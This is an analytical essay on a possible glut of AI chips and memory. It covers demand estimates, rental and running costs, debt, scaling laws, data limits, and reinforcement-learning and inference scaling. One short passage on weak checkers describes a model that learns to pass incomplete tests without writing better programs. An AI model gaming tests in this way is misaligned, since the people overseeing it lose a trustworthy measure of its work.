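But the estimate of current supply shows plenty of capacity for some kinds of work. The table shows how many tokens all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate with Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

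| Text the model reads per request | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion |

Sevilla estimated demand at between 0.2 and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could therefore serve at least five times the demand if requests were short. With the long texts that agents read, the chips would not meet demand unless it was near the bottom of the range.

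The tenfold figure is also a poor measure of demand for hardware, because it counts only tokens that the available chips could produce. If tokens served grew tenfold while hardware capacity grew 3.4-fold, each token must have needed about two-thirds less hardware, unless many chips had been idle before. Sevilla acknowledges that smaller and more efficient models probably made the growth possible.

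Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, gives more reasons to doubt that demand is growing as fast as token counts. Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion a month a year later, an increase of less than sevenfold. Some of that increase came from AI summaries that Google adds to search results unasked. Chinese companies sell some tokens below cost, and agents spend many tokens rereading the same text, which customers will try to avoid once they watch their bills. Allowing for these effects, Matsuoka guesses that underlying demand is growing two- to threefold a year.

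That guess looks too low for 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rate had already risen 3.5-fold by late August, and that money came from customers who chose to pay. Whether demand can keep up depends on how fast the hardware grows and how much less of it each token needs:

token growth needed = growth in hardware capacity ÷ (1 − yearly saving per token)

Matsuoka assumes a 30% annual saving in data read from memory. The table applies this saving to three rates of hardware growth. The second row uses Europe 2031's forecast for 2027 to 2029, with chips that do 30% more work per watt each year.

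| Hardware growth | Capacity growth per year | Token growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Matsuoka's estimate of announced plans | 1.4-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Europe 2031 | 1.9-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Sevilla's estimate of the current trend | 3.4-fold | 4.9-fold |

Demand is probably above the first two thresholds now, but it would have to stay there for years. Matsuoka calculates that if token use grew only 1.5-fold a year, about 45% of the hardware would be in use by 2029, even though customers would be using 3.4 times as many tokens as in 2026. This is close to what happened with fibre, where the market kept growing, but much more slowly than the builders had planned for.

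### Contracts, restraint and the value of old chips

Memory makers have two defences they lacked in earlier cycles. Large customers have signed multi-year contracts, and most HBM is made to customers' requirements, which TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* says has made the memory market less cyclical. The contracts will probably slow a fall in prices rather than prevent it, since SK Hynix's prices still follow the market within an agreed range. Customised memory is also harder to sell to another buyer if the original customer cancels.

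Manufacturers have promised restraint too. PC Gamer reported that Samsung said it would match its investment to demand and prices to limit the risk of oversupply. IDC (2026) thinks such restraint helped cause the shortage, and expects supply to stay tight in important segments beyond 2027. But by November 2026 Samsung had broken ground on HBM packaging lines that will cost about $34 billion. Companies find it hard to limit investment while their rivals expand and profits are at a record.

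Data-centre owners have long contracts as well. Patel says more than 98% of CoreWeave's computing capacity is rented out on contracts of over three years. These contracts protect the owner only while the customer can pay. Oracle has orders worth about $523 billion, which Matsuoka says depend heavily on OpenAI. Press reports put OpenAI's total commitments at about $1.15 trillion, though some of the agreements in that total are much less binding than a signed contract.

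The rise in H100 rents is better evidence against a current glut, because buyers could have chosen newer chips if enough had been available. Patel describes two ways to value an old chip. The first is to compare it with newer chips. Each generation does three or four times as much work as the last but costs only 1.5 to 2 times as much, so an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 should rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. The second is to consider what the chip can earn. An H100 can run today's models, which are better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so it produces more valuable work than it did when it was new.

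The second method explains the market during a shortage, when customers will pay for any chip that can do the work. If new chips become plentiful, the first method will apply again. Critics such as the investor Michael Burry, who thinks a GPU's economic life is three years or less, may therefore have been right but too early. An owner who expects an H100 to keep earning $2.40 an hour for a decade is assuming that the shortage will last.

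### When an idle chip is worth switching on

The purchase price of a chip no longer matters once the owner has paid it. The owner should run the chip whenever it earns more than its running cost, even if it will never earn back its purchase price. An H100 uses about 1.8 kilowatts, including the rest of the server, cooling and losses. Matsuoka assumes electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour and 25 cents an hour for staff, networking and maintenance:

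1.8 × $0.08 + $0.25 ≈ $0.39 an hour

The full cost, including the purchase, is about $1.40 an hour by Patel's estimate. The two figures divide the market into three ranges.

| H100 rent per hour | What the owner should do |
|---|---|
| Above $1.40 | Run it, and consider buying more if newer chips are unavailable |
| $0.39 to $1.40 | Run it, but don't buy more |
| Below $0.39 | Switch it off, or sell it to someone with cheaper power |

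The last threshold, the rent below which owners switch chips off, could be even lower. Switching off one chip saves its electricity, about 14 cents an hour, but may not reduce staff costs. Rents could therefore fall more than 80% from $2.40 an hour before owners switched off working H100s. At Patel's figure of $0.70 for 2027, owners would still keep them running. If the next generation of chips followed the same pattern, an H100 would be worth $0.35 to $0.47 an hour, and many would be close to retirement.

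In a glut, owners would switch off their oldest chips first. Matsuoka compares chips by the cost of moving a petabyte of data from memory. This is a good measure for generating text, because memory bandwidth sets the speed. The figures below come from that model, though the running costs for the two newer chips are calculated from its assumptions. They include power for the chip and for the site's cooling and other overheads, but not for the rest of the server.

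| Chip | Running cost per petabyte | Full cost per petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| H100, already paid for | 5.4 cents | – |
| GB300, bought in 2026 | 2.5 cents | 17.4 cents |
| Rubin, bought in 2028 after memory prices fall | 1.3 cents | 8.5 cents |

A company that has to buy a new Rubin can't undercut an H100 that someone already owns, because the Rubin's full cost is higher than the H100's running cost. But a company with idle Rubins can charge 4 cents a petabyte and still make money, which would force the H100s out of this market. A shortage of power has a similar effect because Rubin moves more than twice as much data per watt. If a site has no spare electricity and a petabyte sells for more than about 11 cents, the owner earns more by replacing its H100s with Rubins.

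### What borrowed money changes

Companies that borrow to expand must also repay their lenders whether or not the chips are in use. The Bank of England estimates that the largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Some of these commitments are held by separate companies that own data centres and rely on leases or guarantees from the technology firms, so outsiders can't easily tell who would bear the losses.

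In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular because suppliers invest in their own customers, who use the money to buy from them. If OpenAI earned less than expected, it might pay Oracle less, and Oracle might then order fewer chips from Nvidia.

Suppose a company builds a one-gigawatt data centre for $38 billion and borrows half the money at 6% over five years. According to Newswav, the Bank reported in December 2025 that large technology firms would raise about half of their AI infrastructure spending from outside, mostly as debt. The company's loan payments would be about $4.5 billion a year. Running the site with GB200s would cost about another $2 billion a year at Matsuoka's rates.

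| Yearly income from the site | Result |
|---|---|
| $10 billion (Patel's rough figure for rent) | The owner pays its lenders and recovers its own money |
| $6.5 billion | The owner can just pay its lenders and running costs |
| $2–6.5 billion | The owner defaults, but the site is worth running |
| Below $2 billion | The site loses money even without debt |

The chips still work after a default. If a new owner buys the site from the lenders for $10 billion, it needs only about $4 billion a year in revenue to cover running costs and recover the purchase price over five years, before interest. Bankruptcies could therefore lower the price of compute, as they did with fibre, though lawsuits could keep some sites closed for months.

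Investors have become more nervous. Shares in Samsung and SK Hynix fell by about a third in the three months to 20 November, Lee reported. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week that month, although prices partly recovered. Samsung had just reported the highest quarterly operating profit of any company in the world, so the fall reflects doubts about future demand more than weak sales today. Lower share prices still affect the buildout by making it more expensive for companies to raise money.

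### Supply outruns demand, or demand collapses

The Asian analysts who warn about new fabs mostly worry that supply will grow faster than demand, even as demand keeps growing. Handy instead fears that demand will collapse. He estimates that Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI spend about 40% of their revenue on capital investment, and he doubts that AI demand is growing fast enough to justify that spending. Webull quotes Hwang as saying that "the ultimate risk would be a downturn in AI capital expenditure".

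| | Supply outruns growing demand | Demand collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Rents for chips | Fall below full cost over a year or more | Could fall towards running cost within months |
| Prices of new chips | Makers cut their margins to keep selling | Makers compete with used chips from bankrupt owners |
| New orders | Level off or shrink | Customers cancel whatever they can |
| Developers' revenue | Still rising | Falling, or far below plan |
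| New loans | Available at higher interest | Hard to get for any but the richest companies |

How much hardware a developer can use depends on its budget as well as the price:

change in compute = change in budget ÷ change in price

The figures in the next table are only examples, but after a 70% fall, a price that had covered an H100's full cost would cover only about its running cost.

| Case | Budget | Price | Compute the developer can rent |
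|---|---|---|---|
| Supply outruns demand | up 25% | down 30% | 1.8 times as much |
| Demand collapses, developer keeps half its budget | down 50% | down 70% | 1.7 times as much |
| Demand collapses, developer loses most of its funding | down 80% | down 70% | 0.7 times as much |

A collapse in demand can therefore still give a developer more compute, as long as its budget falls by a smaller percentage than the price. But the gain would not last as long as it would if supply outran growing demand. In that case, better chips continue to arrive and developers can still afford some of them. After a collapse, manufacturers would stop expanding, as memory makers did in 2023, and the surplus chips would get older each year.

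The two kinds of glut could also arrive at different times. Supply is unlikely to exceed growing demand before the new plants raise their output in 2028, but demand or funding could collapse in any year. In Matsuoka's worst case, demand for data from memory peaks in 2027 and the crash comes in 2028, just as new memory plants open. Matsuoka gives a crash by 2030 a probability of 25%, a personal judgement rather than a result of the model. This seems reasonable, given how much of the buildout depends on a few customers and on revenue that has grown quickly for only a few years.

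### Who could use the cheap hardware

A developer gains from lower rents only when it can sign a new contract. Patel says that OpenAI has rented most of its compute on five-year contracts. Those contracts gave it an advantage during the shortage, but in a glut it would still owe the old prices while a competitor could rent the same chips for much less. Its suppliers might agree to new terms if they would otherwise lose their largest customer. Google and Meta are in a stronger position because their advertising businesses could pay for AI research through a downturn, and they could buy chips or whole sites from companies that failed.

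Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need much less hardware. The table shows what two known final training runs would cost if every GPU-hour were priced at the H100 rate.

| Training run | GPU-hours | At $2.40 an hour | At $0.70 | At $0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.8 million | $6.7 million | $2.0 million | $1.1 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.8 million | $74 million | $22 million | $12 million |

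At the lower prices, a well-funded university group could afford the smaller run, but it would also need money for experiments, data and experienced engineers. Matsuoka expects further savings from better methods. Someone who starts from an existing open model could match the previous generation of leading models for about $40 million in 2026 and $5 million in 2030.

Universities would benefit even if they never trained a large model. A research group with a fixed grant could buy about six times as many H100-hours at $0.39 as at $2.40. It would also compete with fewer companies for machines.

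Governments have the most freedom to buy in a glut, because national laboratories pay for computers from public budgets and don't have to earn the money back by selling tokens. Matsuoka expects Chinese state-backed investment to continue through a downturn that would force Western companies to cut back. A government could also buy a bankrupt data centre for its own researchers, but it would have to decide quickly. If approval took three years, the chips would offer less than half the computing power per dollar of new ones.

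Large training runs need tens of thousands of chips with fast links between them. If lenders sold a failed site one rack at a time, the buyers could run existing models or do small experiments, but none would have enough linked chips to train a leading model. The surplus would be most useful to AI developers if a buyer could afford to keep the large sites intact.

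## What more hardware achieves with today's algorithms

Besides running more experiments, a developer with cheap hardware can train a larger model on more text, do more reinforcement learning, or let a finished model work longer on each task. If algorithms stay the same, all three have diminishing returns, though at different rates.

### Ten and a hundred times more training compute

In initial training, or pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the losses of models of many sizes:

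L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to train a larger model on less text.

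*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, gives Hoffmann's constants more precisely than the original paper did:

L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

If the developer chooses the best N and D for each compute budget, the loss above the floor E is proportional to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b), which is about −0.155. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore reduces the loss above the floor by about 30% (10^−0.155 ≈ 0.70).

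The table starts from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used in Grok 4's training run, the largest it knew of. For simplicity, the table counts all of this compute as pretraining, although some of it went to reinforcement learning. The last column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct next token.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the floor | Probability of the correct token |
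|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.9 trillion | 94 trillion | 0.079 | 17.0% |
| 10 times more | 2.5 trillion | 330 trillion | 0.055 | 17.4% |
| 100 times more | 7.2 trillion | 1,150 trillion | 0.039 | 17.7% |

Starting from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.024 and the second by 0.017. By the same formula, the previous hundredfold increase lowered it by 0.082, twice as much as the next one would.

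These numbers are rough, because Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to much smaller runs. The replication found a significantly different exponent for data, 0.366 instead of 0.285. With the replication's exponents, a tenfold increase removes 34% of the loss above the floor instead of 30%, and a hundredfold increase removes 56% instead of 51%. *Skaling* (2026) tested how well such formulas extrapolate. When fitted to a restricted set of runs, the standard formula had about six times the error of a newer one that links model size and data, measured far outside the fitted range. The two did almost equally well when fitted to a full set.

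### Why a small fall in loss can matter

The small rise from 17.0% to 17.4% applies to every token, so its effect compounds over a text. Over 1,000 tokens, a loss 0.024 lower makes the model's probability for the whole text about 20 billion times higher.

The average also doesn't show where the improvement happens. Most of a text is either easy for any model to predict or unpredictable for all of them, so gains can be concentrated in the few places where the model has to know or work out something. On long tasks, small gains in reliability compound. If an agent gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, it finishes the task without an error 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it does so 61% of the time.

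Small experiments show that a fall in loss is a good sign that a model has improved, but a poor guide to how much better it will be at a particular task. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model by 0.03. Its score rose by 10.2 points on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, but by only 2.2 on SciQ, which asks science questions, and it improved on only six of eight measures. In another experiment, described below, a 0.14 fall in loss raised average accuracy by only 5%.

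Past models also provide evidence about the effect of more compute. According to Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute and brought large new abilities. But OpenAI also improved its methods between versions, so more compute explains only part of the gain. GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, was widely seen as a disappointment. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5 then broke the pattern of ever larger training runs.

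GPT-4.5 shows that a larger model can perform worse than a smaller one with better training. Because the two models differed in training as well as size, the comparison doesn't establish that increasing size has stopped helping.

### When the text runs out

In the table, a hundredfold increase in compute needs 1,150 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the supply. After allowing for quality and repeated use, Epoch estimated that between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens would be usable in 2030.

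The tenfold run fits within even the lowest estimate, but the hundredfold run may not, depending partly on the constants used. The common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter would reduce the hundredfold run's needs to about 410 trillion tokens. The replication's exponents also suggest increasing model size and data at nearly the same rate, so the table may overstate how much text large runs need.

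A developer with no new text could put all its extra compute into a larger model. With data held at 94 trillion tokens, the formula predicts that loss would fall by 0.020 with ten times the compute and 0.028 with a hundred times, compared with 0.024 and 0.040 if data grew too. The fixed-data estimates are probably optimistic, because Xu and colleagues found that a shortage of data hurts large models more than small ones, whereas under Hoffmann's formula it hurts them equally.

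Repeating the text is the simplest remedy. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in which training on the same data up to four times was almost as good as training on new data, but the gains from further repetition quickly shrank. Four passes over 400 trillion tokens would supply 1,600 trillion, enough for the hundredfold run. That assumes the result holds for models far larger than those in the experiments.

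In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked what a developer should do with unlimited compute and a fixed amount of text. They used only 200 million tokens so that they could apply far more compute than normal for that amount of data. With the standard method, models soon began to overfit, meaning they memorised their training text and got worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

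The researchers fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. The best value for their largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. They also trained ensembles and averaged their predictions. The models in an ensemble differ only in their random starting points and the order of the data. To compare methods, the researchers estimated how much more text the standard method would need to match each result. Losses in the table cannot be compared with those above because the text and models differ.

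| Method | Estimated loss with unlimited compute | Equivalent increase in data, unlimited compute | Equivalent increase in data, best model actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | – | – |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29-fold | 2.09-fold |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17-fold | 3.75-fold |

The best ensemble also scored an average of 9% higher on three standard tests than the best model without strong weight decay. Running several models for every answer takes a lot of compute, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained on the output of an eight-model ensemble kept 83% of the improvement.

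The method uses an enormous amount of compute. The best ensemble contained five models, each with 140 times as many parameters as the 20-to-1 rule suggests for 200 million tokens. If each made about 16 passes over the text, as the researchers' settings imply, the total was:

140 × 16 × 5 ≈ 11,000 times the compute of one normal training run

A hundredfold increase in hardware would therefore supply only a small part of the compute this recipe needs. The experiments also used about two million times less text than Epoch AI's lowest estimate for 2030. The gains held up to 1.6 billion tokens, which is encouraging but still far below the scale of a leading model.

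Synthetic data, text that a model writes for training, is another way to use spare compute. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a larger model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times. Training on the real and rewritten text lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, the same improvement as using 1.48 times as much real data, and then the gains levelled off. Making one long document from each original worked better. When the researchers inserted explanations linking each part to the next, the improvement matched using 1.80 times as much real data, and average test accuracy rose by 9% instead of 5%.

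Part of that improvement may have come from the larger model, which had learned from far more text than the 200 million tokens in the experiment. A developer whose best model had already used all the available text could not gain knowledge this way. The researchers give reasons to expect a model could also improve from its own rewriting, but they did not train one from scratch to do it.

Xu and colleagues hid random words in some of the training text so that the model could not rely as much on memorised passages. With strong weight decay already in use, this helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much data.

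These methods make a data shortage less serious, although none of them can produce unlimited new information from compute. Developers may hardly need them for a tenfold increase in compute, but they would probably help with a hundredfold increase. Beyond that, the outcome depends on how well they work at scales nobody has tested.

### More reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers can use more hardware to let a model make more attempts at each task. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how much this helps. They trained models on about 53,000 maths problems, kept 1,000 for testing, and found that the success rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

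R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C is the compute spent so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and the curve correctly predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

The steepness parameter B was about 2 for the recommended method in the 16,000-hour experiments. At that value, a model that had made half of the possible gain would reach 90% of it with three times the compute and 99% with ten times. A hundred times the compute would add almost nothing more. The method had a ceiling of about 61% on the test problems, which extra hardware alone could not have raised.

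But a developer can raise the ceiling by changing the model or how it is trained. In the same study, a larger model had a much higher ceiling, and passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Letting models write longer solutions also raised the ceiling. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists two more factors, the training tasks and the quality of the system that checks the answers. Some of these changes need more hardware but no new algorithm, though writing good tasks also takes people.

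*What Broke & Why* (2026) attributes the plateau to saturation. In small-scale training, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally, so progress stops once it finds them nearly every time. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results. After training on maths, the models usually solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

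About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model did not use in 16 attempts at the same question. The original model may already have been capable of some of these strategies, since 16 attempts can easily miss a rare one.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning work best together. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to train them on chess puzzles. They chose chess because a computer can check every move. A model's loss after pretraining predicted how well it would play after a given amount of reinforcement learning. As the total training budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. The researchers saw a similar link between pretraining and later gains in a one-billion-parameter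 maths model. If the pattern holds for much larger models, a developer with ten times more hardware should increase both kinds of training.

There is less evidence from leading models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model's success rate rose steadily with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute, including on new tasks. The announcement shows no plateau, but companies have little reason to publish results that show one.

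Ord looked at charts for OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and found that 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME, an American maths competition, from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. The early increases added little to total training compute because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by a factor of 5.5. Ord concluded that developers were close to the end of the gains they could get from reinforcement learning with little extra compute.

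Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord's estimate rests on a few points from charts with no numbers on one axis. It adds that Khatri's method improved more than twice as fast as an older one, so better methods can make the curve steeper. These objections are a good reason not to rely on the 10,000-fold figure. But if algorithms stop improving, developers can only adopt the better methods that already exist, and once they have, Ord's pessimism becomes more plausible.

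### More computing for each answer

Extra hardware improves results fastest when it is used for inference, because no new model has to be trained. In OpenAI's chart, using 100 times more inference compute raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. The score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so ten times more compute would add about 30 percentage points. Ord found a similar slope for several other models and tests, but some combinations of model and test levelled off below 80%.

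Longer reasoning is one way to spend this compute. Another is to make many separate attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A model's average success rate can overstate the benefit of repeated attempts, because some problems may be beyond the model. Cheng and colleagues' untrained model solved 3.8% of BoxNet problems on the first attempt. If it had a 3.8% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 attempts, but it solved only 34%.

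Several agents can also work on a problem together. Meta reports that a team of agents did better than one agent that thought for longer, with users waiting about as long in both cases. A team can use more chips at once, while a single chain of reasoning must go step by step.

Generating many attempts at a problem helps only if someone can tell which one succeeded. A computer can check a formal proof, run tests on a program or compare a number with a known answer, but it can't easily check a business plan or a historical argument. Developers can instead choose the model's most common answer, but this fails when the model tends to make the same mistake. If 10% of its attempts give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong one, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

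Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, since a bad checker rewards bad answers. A model that learns to write programs by passing incomplete tests may get better at passing the tests without writing better programs. More hardware will therefore bring larger and more reliable gains in mathematics and programming than in work that people have to judge. Developers can use models or human experts as judges, but the training can then be no better than their judgments.

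Extra inference also costs money every time it is used, while the cost of training can be shared among all users. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in cost would be offset in two or three years. But most of that fall comes from better models and methods. If hardware alone improved, at 30% a year, the same reduction would take more than 17 years. A glut that cut hardware prices by 70% would shorten this by less than five years.

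### How large one training run can get

Developers could have enough chips for the tenfold and hundredfold runs in the scaling-law table fairly soon. Epoch AI puts a training run on 100 million H100-equivalents at 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At that ratio, the tenfold run would need about 560,000 H100-equivalents and the hundredfold run about 5.6 million. Meta's Prometheus site already had 760,000 in May 2026. No single planned site is large enough for the hundredfold run, so a developer would have to link several or train for longer.

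Training across several sites requires very fast connections, because the chips have to exchange updates throughout the run. Epoch AI estimated that connections of 4 to 20 petabits a second, which would be in line with existing trends, could support runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Even the smallest of these runs would use six times as much compute as the hundredfold run.

The latency wall, a limit set by training steps that must happen in order, is further away. Developers can process more text in each update of the model, but past a certain point the extra text barely improves the update. Epoch AI estimated the resulting limit at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, at least 60 times the compute of the hundredfold run.

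Those estimates are for pretraining. Reinforcement learning can leave chips idle for longer, especially when one attempt at a task takes hours. Khatri and colleagues reduced the idle time by letting some chips keep generating attempts with a slightly outdated model while others trained the new one.

Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. This source of growth may run out after 2027, as runs approach their practical limit of about a year.

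Practical difficulties may stop developers well before they reach any physical limit. Lockwood (2026) describes these difficulties in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, drawing on experience supporting a very large training run at Microsoft. The chips, network equipment and software were all new, so they failed in ways no one had seen before, and specialists had to watch the run day and night. A run could also go wrong after weeks of work and leave an unusable model.

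Lockwood, who now works for the infrastructure company VAST, also looked at about two dozen recent training runs and found that most used moderately sized clusters for hours or days. The sample may not include the largest developers, but the finding fits Patel's account that Anthropic used little of its hardware to train Mythos.

Lockwood's strongest objection is that very large models are expensive to use. OpenAI charged 15 times as much per token for its very large model as for its main one. A hardware glut would weaken this objection, because a 70% fall in hardware prices would cut the large model's cost to about 4.5 times what the smaller one cost before. The developer could also train a smaller model on the large one's output, as Kim and colleagues did with their ensembles. Customers would still prefer the smaller model for most work, so large training runs would be worthwhile only if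 they produced much better results.

### Whether users take all the new capacity

Serving users could absorb much of the new hardware. Suppose a developer starts with Patel's split of 40% for inference and 60% for research and training. Its total capacity then grows tenfold, from 1 unit to 10, and inference takes 80% of the new total. Research and training still grow 3.3-fold, from 0.6 units to 2. They would stay at 0.6 units only if inference grew more than 23-fold.

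That could happen during a shortage, when customers pay high prices and each chip used for training means lost revenue. It is unlikely in a glut, because paying customers don't want all the capacity and the developer can train on the spare chips without turning anyone away, provided it can still pay for them.

### Hardware overhang

Some writers expect accumulated hardware to cause a sudden jump in AI abilities. They call this a hardware overhang, but use the term for different situations. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a world that already has enough chips to run many copies of a powerful system when someone first develops it. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* points out that the chips used to train such a system could also run many copies after training. In debates about pausing AI development, the term usually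 means that developers could use hardware built during the pause to catch up quickly afterwards.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, from 21 case studies and a database of 135 technologies. It looked for cases where an outside event stopped a technology's progress while an important input kept improving, and the technology then rapidly caught up with its old trend. It found no good example.

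The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, during which engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though they didn't quite reach the level the earlier trend would have predicted. Few people were spending money on record-breaking cars, so there was little pressure to use the new engines sooner. Optical fibre and particle accelerators also had pauses followed by fast growth, but those pauses ended when engineers found better designs.

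AI Impacts suggests several reasons for the lack of examples. Temporary bans often become permanent, investors and skilled workers leave, and makers of the input sell less and so improve it more slowly. The first reason doesn't apply to a glut caused by overbuilding. The others do apply if demand collapses, although the chips already delivered would still be there. The search is therefore good evidence against assuming a jump, but weaker evidence about what would happen with a large stock of idle AI chips.

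A developer that started increasing the size of its training runs again might return to its earlier trend, or it might continue at its old rate from a lower level. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* predicts an outcome between these two. The scaling law limits how much there is to catch up on. If developers kept their largest run at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for several years and then increased it tenfold, the loss would fall by 0.024, the same as with a gradual increase. The improvement would come all at once, but only after months of training and any failures in the larger system.

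Idle chips could run more copies of existing models almost immediately. In Matsuoka's slow-demand scenario, about 45% of the hardware would be in use in 2029. Using the rest would increase the amount of AI work about 2.2-fold, less than the 4.6-fold growth in capacity to run agents in the year to mid-2026. If users put all the extra capacity into longer reasoning, scores would rise by about ten percentage points on the AIME curve.

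## How more hardware affects the search for better algorithms

Researchers find better algorithms mainly by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Algorithmic progress can still slow when hardware is plentiful, for example if good ideas become harder to find or a developer has too few researchers to use its chips. But more hardware helps counter such a slowdown by allowing more experiments, particularly now that AI systems can do some of the research.

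### What experiments cost

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how an improvement gets into a model. Researchers design the change, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, and look for bugs. If it works, they add it to the training run of a main model. A failure at any of these steps can delay the rest.

Epoch AI estimated how much of OpenAI's spending on compute went on this work in 2024. Press reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The $1 billion was only part of the research cost, which OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, making the full cost $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D). It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for released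 models. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days.

OpenAI's final training runs together cost about $500 million. The other 90% of its R&D compute went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers.

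| Company | R&D compute spending over a year | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax may have a higher share because a company behind the leaders can copy what works and skip some experiments, but Z.ai's figure doesn't fit that explanation. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is smaller than their share of the spending.

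OpenAI's other $4.5 billion would have paid for 900 experiments at $5 million each. With ten times the hardware, a developer could run ten times as many experiments of the same size, or the same number at ten times the size. The better choice depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in a large model.

### Gains that appear only in large models

Small experiments are a poor guide to some of the most important algorithmic inventions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which inventions made pretraining more efficient between 2012 and 2023, starting from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had produced a 22,000-fold gain.

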